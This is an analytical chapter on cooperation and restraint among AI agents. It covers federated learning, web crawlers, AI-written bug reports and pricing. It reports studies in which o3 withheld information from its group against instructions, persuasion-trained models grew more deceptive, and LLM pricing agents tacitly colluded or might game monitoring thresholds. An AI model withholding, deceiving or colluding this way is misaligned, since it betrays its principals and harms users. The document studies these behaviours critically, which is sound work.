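When a problem is too hard for any agent to solve alone, the original scheme can make a joint effort worthwhile, but an agent still has no reason to contribute if nobody else does. This is the trust problem of a stag hunt, and the server's operator can solve it by committing to contribute some data itself.

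### Joint training over many rounds

Organisations that train a model together often do so repeatedly, because their records change. *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Chen, 2021) studies federated learning between companies or hospitals, in which each participant trains the model on its own data and sends only the changes to the model to a central server, which combines them. Hospitals might run a round of training every week, and banks every month.

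In a single round, the organisations that value accuracy most relative to their computing costs use all their data. At most one other uses only part of its data, and the rest free-ride. Over many rounds, organisations can sustain larger contributions through grim trigger, in which they punish any defection by returning permanently to the one-round amounts.

The earlier threshold for δ, (T − R)/(T − P), still applies, with costs in place of payoffs. For the four agents above, cooperating costs each agent 100 a round. An agent that cheats does best by contributing nothing, which lowers its cost to 66.7 for that round. If cooperation then breaks down and the agents split the smaller dataset equally, each agent's cost rises to 125 a round, so the threshold is 33.3/58.3, or about 0.57.

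However, the threat doesn't deter the other three agents if one agent would collect all 100 samples after a breakdown, because they would then bear 100 each, the same as when they cooperate. To avoid this problem, Zhang and colleagues limit the data they ask of free-riders so that every organisation is better off than in the one-round equilibrium. Some organisations may still contribute nothing.

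In the simulations, where δ is 0.8, the number of free-riders among 200 organisations falls from 137 to 1. In a case with 181 organisations, the amount of data they use rises by 82 per cent. These figures are predictions for rational organisations under the model's assumptions, not observations of hospitals.

The model assumes that the same organisations keep taking part with no known end date and that everyone learns how much data each one used. A consortium of named hospitals could meet these conditions, but a changing group of agents could not. The server must also verify the contributions, which is difficult when the data never leave their owner. Zhang and colleagues suggest using secure hardware for this.

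### Withholding information for no gain

Agents can also fail to share data they already have, even when sending it is free. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models from 2025, running each in groups of ten copies. Each group held 100 pieces of information and had twenty rounds to complete tasks that each needed four pieces. A public directory showed which agent held each piece. Asking and sending were free, and a sender kept its own copy. Every agent had instructions to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate.

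A script that asked for every missing piece, sent whatever others requested and submitted each task as soon as possible completed 204 tasks on average. To separate unwillingness from incompetence, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version the system made all the requests, so the agents mainly had to answer them. In the other it answered all requests truthfully, so the agents only had to ask and submit. The number of completed tasks, as a percentage of the script's, was:

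| | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 mini did almost as well as the script when the system answered requests for them, so they could do the tasks, but they did badly when they had to send information themselves. In the normal game, GPT-5 mini answered only 45 per cent of requests truthfully. In about 39 per cent of its private notes, o3 explicitly discussed withholding or bargaining, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes.

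The evidence against o3-mini is weaker. It answered about 95 per cent of requests in the normal game, but completed far fewer tasks when the system made the requests automatically. That should make things easier for a willing agent, so the extra messages may have overwhelmed it.

This is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent earns the same from a round whether it sends a piece or keeps it, like the two agents with files to send in the earlier example. A selfish agent might hold a piece back to trade for another one later, and o3's notes suggest it intended something similar. But o3's instructions were to maximise the group's revenue, and bargaining delayed everybody's tasks.

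An indifferent agent should need only a small bonus to cooperate. With a bonus for senders of a tenth of a task's value per piece, o3's score rose from 17 to about 49 per cent of the script's. GPT-5 mini improved more when it was simply told to request what it needed, send what others asked for and submit at once, which roughly doubled its score. Some of the withholding may therefore have occurred because the models failed to work out what the group's goal required.

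### Crawlers on the public web

The public web is probably the largest dataset that AI systems share. Companies collect it with crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically to train models, build search indexes or answer a user's question. The content is like a public good because copying a page does not use it up, but every request takes some of the capacity of the site's servers, which are a common-pool resource.

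*Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* (Petrillo and Müller, 2025), a presentation by staff of the foundation that hosts Wikipedia, reports that the foundation's bandwidth use had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, largely because of bots. Bots accounted for 35 per cent of page views but 65 per cent of the most resource-intensive traffic. People mostly read popular pages, which are stored on nearby servers, while crawlers also fetch obscure pages that have to come from the main data centres. The foundation warned in a statement reproduced by The Signpost (2025) that the growing load left less room for surges of readers after major news. In March 2026 it announced limits on automated requests across its programming interfaces, according to a notice copied in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits*.

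Some of this load benefits nobody. In *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy gives figures from Cloudflare, whose network serves more than a fifth of the web, suggesting that over half of the crawling by well-behaved bots fetches pages that have not changed since the last visit. Petrillo and Müller add that several teams at one company may collect the same data separately. A signal that a page has not changed would save money for both the crawler's operator and the site, so this waste is a coordination problem. In July 2026 Cloudflare began a research programme to test such signals.

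Crawling for training creates a conflict of interest between AI companies and websites. Search engines and websites had a repeated exchange: sites let crawlers in and received visitors in return. A training crawler cannot send visitors back. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* calculated that in July 2025 Anthropic's crawlers fetched 38,000 pages for every visitor the company sent to a site, down from 286,000 in January. The figure for Perplexity, an AI search company, was 194. PPC Land, a marketing news site, puts Google's at about five. It also reports that by early June 2026 automated systems made 57.4 per cent of all requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network.

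### Requests, blocks and payments

A site can use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that each crawler may fetch. According to Cloudflare (2025), more than 3.8 million domains used its service to refuse training through this file. But the file blocks nothing by itself. Petrillo and Müller found that some crawlers ignore it, get around request limits or give a false identity. Cloudflare now offers site owners a tool that shows which crawlers follow the file, so that the owners can block the others.

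Google, Apple and Microsoft each use the same crawler to collect pages for both search and training. A site that blocks Google's crawler risks losing its visitors from search, while Google loses one site among millions. A single site's threat to block the crawler is therefore not very credible, but a company that acts for many sites has more bargaining power.

In July 2026, Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, announced that Cloudflare would use this power. From 15 September, any customer that blocked training would also block crawlers that combined it with search. Cloudflare softened the plan before it took effect. Under the revised version, which Lee, in *Say it once*, describes, such a crawler can still collect pages for search if its operator meets four conditions:

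- It respects a site's refusal of training in robots.txt.
- It lets sites opt out of AI summaries.
- It reports which pages it made available for training, along with figures on search results.
- It can show publicly that refusing training does not hurt a site's ordinary search results.

Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced the new controls on 15 September and described them as part of a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, reported that Google and Apple honoured sites' refusals to allow AI training, while Microsoft Bing's support for refusals made through robots.txt was still pending. A threat appears to have led to an agreement, although the announcements do not show that it did.

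A site can also charge crawlers for access. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl lets a publisher choose whether to admit each crawler free, charge it or block it, and Cloudflare handles the billing. The site's response to a crawler that has not paid can include prices and licence terms.

Charging several buyers for access can fund content that no single buyer would pay for. Suppose an article costs 100 to write and is worth 70 to each of two AI companies. Neither would pay the full cost alone, but charging each company 50 would cover it. This works only if the site can deny access to a company that does not pay, since otherwise each would wait for the other to fund the article.

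The number of crawls is a poor measure of an article's value, because a company may fetch a page once and use it in thousands of answers. Conroy says Cloudflare is therefore testing payment per use with the search companies Ceramic.ai and You.com. Wikimedia's mission rules out a paywall, so the organisation instead sells heavy users a service suited to their needs and asks everyone who reuses its content to credit the source, as its licences require.

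### Which crawlers have something to lose

How well these rules work depends on whether a crawler returns, whether a site can recognise it and what it loses if it breaks them:

| | Does it return? | Can a site recognise it? | What can it lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search crawler | Yes, to keep its index current | Usually | Access to updated pages, though the site also loses visitors |
| Declared training crawler | Yes, if it wants new material | Usually | Access to future pages |
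| Disguised crawler | Perhaps under another name | Not reliably | One of its identities |

A site's threat to exclude a company is weaker for training than for search. A search index needs regular updates, but Lee and Becker note that training absorbs a site's data into the model permanently. A site with a fixed archive therefore has little left to withhold once a company has copied it, though a news site that publishes every hour can still withhold something valuable.

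Cloudflare makes a bot's identity more valuable by verifying bots whose operators represent them honestly and do not abuse their access. A bot that loses this status can lose access to many sites at once, including sites it has never harmed. This resembles the law merchant's public record of cheats, except that Cloudflare can also block them. Verification does not stop an operator that never sought a good reputation and keeps changing its name.

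Even when a crawler is verified, a site can see its visit but not whether the company later uses the page for training. Cloudflare's reporting condition is meant to help, but the reports come from the company that might have broken the rule, so somebody still has to check them.

Stricter identification can also harm people who are not part of the agreement. Petrillo and Müller warn that measures against abusive bots can affect everyone who reuses Wikipedia's content. Lee and Becker accept that small sources of traffic need privacy and that a system based on trusted identities may fail users who cannot safely be identified. They also argue that established search companies gain an unfair advantage by using one crawler for both search and training, which gives newcomers a reason to evade the rules.

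## Sharing users

Several AI systems may serve the same person, who can read and believe only so much of what they send. Restraint among these systems usually helps that person. Rival systems may also compete for the same pool of users. Restraint among rivals can help users if it means less exaggeration, but it costs them money if it means less competition on price.

### When attention and trust are common pools

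Suppose four AI assistants each send Nadia one useful alert a day. A useful alert saves her ten minutes, and reading any alert takes one minute. If she can't tell which alerts are useful until she has read them, reading them is worth her time as long as at least one in ten is useful. The assistants can therefore send up to 36 needless alerts a day between them. At 37 she does better to ignore them all, and every assistant loses its reader, even if only one of them sent the needless alerts. Nadia loses out well before that point, because her daily gain falls from 36 minutes with no needless alerts to 16 minutes with 20 and nothing with 36.

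An assistant may send needless alerts because its developer hears complaints about missed warnings but not about wasted time. The user's attention is overused in the same way as other shared resources, since the sender gets the whole benefit of an extra alert but bears only part of the harm.

If each alert shows who sent it, however, Nadia can mute the noisy assistant, whose 38 alerts take 38 minutes to read and save her only ten, and keep reading alerts from the other three. Trust is therefore a common pool only if people judge the senders together. Their time is a common pool even when they know every sender, because a minute spent on one assistant's alert, accurate or false, is not available for another's.

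People seem to judge AI systems together to some extent. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) describes two experiments on whether one agent's immoral act changes how people see its whole group, and reports in its subtitle that people judge all AIs for the actions of one. But these were moral judgements, and a person who thinks worse of AI in general may still read a useful alert. The review *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* reports that frequent, seldom relevant alerts can cause alert fatigue and low trust. Neither source measures whether one assistant's needless alerts make a person ignore another's.

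### AI-written reports to software maintainers

The best-documented recent case concerns the maintainers of open-source software. They receive security reports from strangers, many of whom now use AI to find flaws and write them up. These AI systems all draw on the maintainers' time, although the maintainers are not their principals.

Reports have become far cheaper to produce than to check. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in labour, or about $36 per finding, compared with about 9 cents to produce each one.

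A bug bounty, which pays for valid reports, makes this imbalance worse. Suppose a valid report earns $1,000. If a report takes $500 worth of work to write, a reporter gains by writing one only if it is more likely than not to be valid. If AI cuts that cost to $1, any chance above one in a thousand is enough. A $50 deposit, lost if the report is invalid, would raise the required chance to about 5 per cent. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder et al., 2006) proposed a more general remedy of this kind, in which recipients have property rights in their attention and senders must bargain for it.

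Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. False AI-written reports to curl became so common during 2025 that the project closed its bounty on 1 February 2026. The news site LWN reports that Stenberg had tried milder remedies first. A form that asked reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, but then people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. Reputation usually has this weakness when people can easily create new identities.

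The false reports then largely stopped, but the workload grew. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written in April, Stenberg said that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15 to 16 per cent were confirmed as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to the October slides, each report takes hours to days to assess, and people running the same tools send duplicates. If a report takes four hours on average, the maintainers spend about 26 hours for each vulnerability they confirm. The reporters are now mostly honest and useful, so curl is short of time more than trust. The reports improved after models got better and the bounty ended, and the figures cannot separate the two effects.

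Google's experience was closer to a collapse of trust. TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026) reported that Google stopped accepting most new vulnerability reports under its reward programme for open-source software from 1 October 2026. Google said the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid. It still accepted some kinds of report, including those about attacks on the software supply chain, but many careful researchers lost a source of income because other people had submitted careless reports.

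Other maintainers have begun to give less weight to reports from strangers, while still listening to people they know. Valsorda (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that maintainers can run the same models as reporters, so a reporter adds little unless the two sides already trust each other. Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, had taught new members to treat every outside report as a favour.

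Senders can also check reports themselves. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This is easier for one organisation that controls all its reports than for thousands of separate reporters, each of whom gains little from holding reports back.

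A cost on sending messages could restrain other senders. *Information congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2009) models people who decide how much to read from the average value of the messages they get, while each sender considers only its own profit. A higher cost of sending can remove the least valuable messages, which raises the average and can lead people to read more. In the model, a single gatekeeper that charges senders does better than recipients who each set their own price, provided that unwanted messages are only a moderate nuisance. A phone's operating system or a platform for bug reports could be the gatekeeper.

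The evidence on maintainers comes mainly from their own accounts. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a broader survey by the Linux Foundation, in which poor AI contributions hit large projects hardest and their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern. None of these sources counts the good reports that went unread because of bad ones, so we can't tell from them how much damage senders do to each other.

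### Rivals for the same audience

Competition for users may also reward systems for misleading them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences with sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o mini played an audience of twenty people with different personalities, who compared two messages, gave their thoughts and picked one.

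El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that the majority preferred. In one version they also trained it to predict what the audience members thought. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages against the original product description, biography or article. The results for that version were (all figures in per cent):

| | Wins against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after |
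|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Misleading content increased in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model invented a silicone case for a watch, and another changed a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. The campaign statements also contained more populist language, and the posts contained more encouragement of harmful behaviour. In a test with real people, the trained Llama's sales pitch beat the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

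The paper's abstract makes higher sales and deception look more closely linked than they are. It sets a 6.3 per cent gain in sales beside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14 per cent is also a relative increase, from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent of messages. Even if every misleading pitch had won, these pitches could have added only 1.3 points to Llama's win rate, out of a gain of 5.9. Unless GPT-4o missed a lot of deception, most of the gain came from something else, so a rule against false claims might reduce a seller's sales only slightly.

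Whether such rivals face a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on how much the training costs. Suppose two sellers share 100 customers equally, and a seller that alone trains its model to persuade at the expense of accuracy takes 6 customers from the other. If both train, each keeps 50. Let *k* be the cost of training to each seller, measured in customers. A seller's payoff is then 56 − *k* if only it trains (T), 50 if neither trains (R), 50 − *k* if both train (P) and 44 if only the other trains (S). This is a Prisoner's Dilemma if *k* is between 0 and 6. At *k* = 2, for example, both sellers train and each ends with a payoff of 48 instead of 50. Both the sellers and their customers would gain from an agreement not to train this way.

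If *k* is zero, training is still dominant, but the sellers lose nothing when both do it. Only the customers are worse off, so the sellers have no selfish reason to agree not to train. If *k* is above 6, for example because courts punish false claims, neither seller trains. El and Zou did not measure *k*. Their simulated audience always had to choose one of two messages, so it could not respond to deception by ignoring both sellers.

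Senders who compete for attention may have a stronger shared interest in restraint. In a related model of "shouting to be heard", Anderson and de Palma find that all senders would prefer less shouting, and that raising the cost of sending messages can make them all better off. Stenberg saw similar behavior among bug reporters, who label every report critical, hoping for a large reward.

### How many sellers can keep prices high

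When rivals compete on price, their restraint harms users. Suppose *n* sellers offer the same product at the same cost, and customers buy from the cheapest. If all charge the monopoly price, they share a total profit of M in each period, so each gets M/*n*. A seller that undercuts the others slightly takes almost all of M once. If the others then cut their prices to cost for good, nobody earns anything afterwards. Keeping the price high is at least as good for each seller if

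(M/*n*)/(1 − δ) ≥ M,

which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two sellers need a δ of at least 0.5, four need 0.75 and ten need 0.9. These values come from the grim-trigger threshold given earlier, with T = M, R = M/*n* and P = 0.

Software makes the condition easier to meet because it can react quickly. If money a year from now is worth 90 per cent as much as money today, and sellers change prices once a year, at most ten of them can sustain the cartel. If they change prices daily, the daily δ is about 0.9997, which in theory is enough for more than 3,000 sellers. A group that large would still have to settle on a price and trust one another to keep to it.

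Slow detection makes the high price harder to sustain. If the others take *m* periods to respond to a price cut, the undercutting seller earns M in each of them, and the condition becomes δᵐ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. At δ = 0.9, five sellers can sustain the high price if the response takes two periods but not if it takes three. A public feed of every seller's prices can speed up detection, so it can help a cartel as well as its customers.

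### Pricing experiments with learning programs and language models

In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that Q-learning programs can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without anyone telling them to. The programs punished price cuts by cutting their own prices, then gradually raised them again. But the programs needed long training and competitors could easily exploit them, so it was doubtful whether firms would use them.

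Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit. The agents could not communicate, and they were told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation.

Prices settled above the one-shot equilibrium under both prompts the researchers compared. In one, they added that the agent should not take actions that undermine profitability. In the other, they encouraged risky experiments and noted that lower prices usually increase sales. The first prompt led to higher prices than the second and to near-monopoly profits, although neither included an instruction to do anything improper.

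The agents' written plans suggest why. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. The agent set substantially higher prices, so the worry about retaliation was at least part of the cause. The main experiment dates from the winter of 2023–24, but Fish and colleagues report in the August 2026 version of the paper that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

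*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared remedies in the same market, using DeepSeek-V3.1. Under the first prompt, with no intervention, prices were 57 per cent of the way from the one-shot equilibrium to the monopoly price. Warning the agents that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 24 per cent. Deducting expected damages from the firms' profits reduced it to 8 per cent, although nobody told the agents about the deductions. Adding a third seller that set random prices near the competitive level pushed prices below the equilibrium for that market. Each figure comes from only seven runs, and under the second prompt prices were below the equilibrium even without a remedy.

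### A written ban and enforced sanctions

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a ban with sanctions in a larger experiment in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms can each make the same two goods, and each firm makes a different one more cheaply than its rival. They can collude by dividing the market, so that each makes only the good it produces more cheaply. Language models had already done this in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), without being told to collude and without communicating.

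The payoffs follow from that earlier study's numbers. The price of each good is 100 minus half the total output, and a unit costs one firm 40 and the other 50. In the one-shot equilibrium, the price is 63.3 and each firm earns 1,444 a round. If the firms divide the market, the price is 70 and each earns 1,800. A firm that also sells the most profitable amount of its rival's good earns 2,000 that round, so division can last under grim trigger if δ is at least 200/556, or about 0.36.

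The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each against a copy of itself and against the other two. In one version there were no rules. In another, the prompt contained a written ban on collusion and market division. In the third, a program watched the market data for signs of collusion, such as firms that specialised too much. It issued warnings, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, and finally suspensions. Firms could earn their way back to good standing. There were 90 runs of each version:

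| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion, per cent of runs | 71 | 69 | 24 |
| Severe collusion, per cent of runs | 50 | 44 | 6 |
| Firms' total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference on average. Two copies of Grok-4 Fast colluded less under the ban (their collusion score fell from 3.20 to 2.40), but two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more (their score rose from 2.93 to 3.60). Sanctions lowered the score for all six pairings.

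Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use essentially the same deterrence condition as for fines on a common pool. With the earlier study's numbers, each firm gains 356 a round by dividing the market. The lowest fine takes 630 of a firm's 1,800 profit, so it deters steady collusion only if the firm expects to pay it in more than 56 per cent of rounds. The highest fine deters it if the firm expects to pay in about 20 per cent of rounds. The program issued 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and acted in 81 of the 90 runs.

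The sanctions may have reduced collusion less than the scores suggest. The program punished specialisation and concentration, and the collusion score measures the same two things, so a firm could improve its score by spreading its output without competing harder. The researchers warn that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds. Profits fell, but that fall includes the fines, so it doesn't show that the firms competed harder. The firms also received a notice every round with their status and advice on how to recover, so the fines may not account for the whole effect. The prices buyers paid would be more convincing evidence.

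### Whose payoff counts

Repetition, mutual observation and punishment support restraint between agents whether or not it benefits anyone else. Two agents that hold back needless alerts can have the same payoffs (3, 2, 1 and 0) as two that hold back from cutting prices, and grim trigger then sustains both arrangements at the same discount factor δ. These payoffs leave out the user, who benefits from fewer needless alerts but pays more when the agents don't cut prices.

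In the Cournot example, the two firms together earn 711 more per round by dividing the market, and their customers lose 889. A rule for maximising the agents' total payoff would therefore encourage the division, while one that also counts customers' losses would forbid it. CoopEval's Traveler's Dilemma counts only the sellers' payoffs.

Adding up everyone's payoffs doesn't always protect users either. Suppose the less efficient firm's cost is 60 instead of 50. Dividing the market now moves production away from a very inefficient producer. The firms gain 578 a round and their customers lose 422, so the total rises by 156 even though customers pay more. Whoever writes the rules has to decide whether a gain to sellers can make up for a loss to buyers, and competition authorities would need to know which standard the rules apply.

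A dashboard that helps agents on a shared cluster restrain one another would also help colluding sellers detect each other's price cuts. An operator could instead send detailed records to an auditor who acts for the users, and give the sellers only what they need to trade. That would make collusion harder to sustain while still allowing deception and spam to be punished.
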